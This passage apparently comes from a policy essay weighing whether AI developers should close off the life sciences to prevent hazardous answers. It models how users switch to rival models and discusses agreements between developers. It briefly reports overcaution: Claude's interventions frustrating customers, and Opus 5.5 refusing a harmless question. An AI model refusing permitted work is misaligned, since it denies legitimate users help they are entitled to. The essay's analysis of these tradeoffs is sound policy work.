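In practice, some users would switch to a rival and others wouldn't. In the example with three fields, closing the life sciences forgoes 60 units of value and prevents 10 expected hazardous answers, or 6 units for each answer prevented. If half of the honest users and half of the malicious ones switch, both totals halve and the ratio stays the same. But malicious users may switch more readily, because they aren't bound by the contracts and privacy rules that may stop a hospital, for example, from sending patients' data to an unfamiliar company. If half of the honest users switch and 95 percent of the malicious ones do, confinement forgoes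 30 units and prevents only half an expected hazardous answer, or 60 units for each answer prevented. Partial competition can therefore be worse for the policy than complete competition, under which confinement at least forgoes no value.

Customers notice restrictions. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions. Constantinides and Quick advise biologists to keep a second model ready for requests that Claude refuses. Hubinger hoped that the wealth from a confined scientific system might keep its owners in the lead, but that would be difficult if the system were barred from the most valuable science.

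Weaker models could handle the harmless question that Opus 5.5 refused, but they might not be able to give as much help with a weapon. Closing a field withholds the help that only the strongest system can give, for as long as that system stays well ahead of its unrestricted rivals. If the lead is one year, the world forgoes one year of benefit, which is about 5 percent of the permanent value at the same discount rate, and gets one more year to prepare vaccines and tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

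An agreement between developers could extend that year. OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict similar kinds of biology, so neither gains much by undercutting the other, and a law could bind companies that don't want to join. But once a developer has published a capable model's parameters, it can't recall the copies, even under an agreement.
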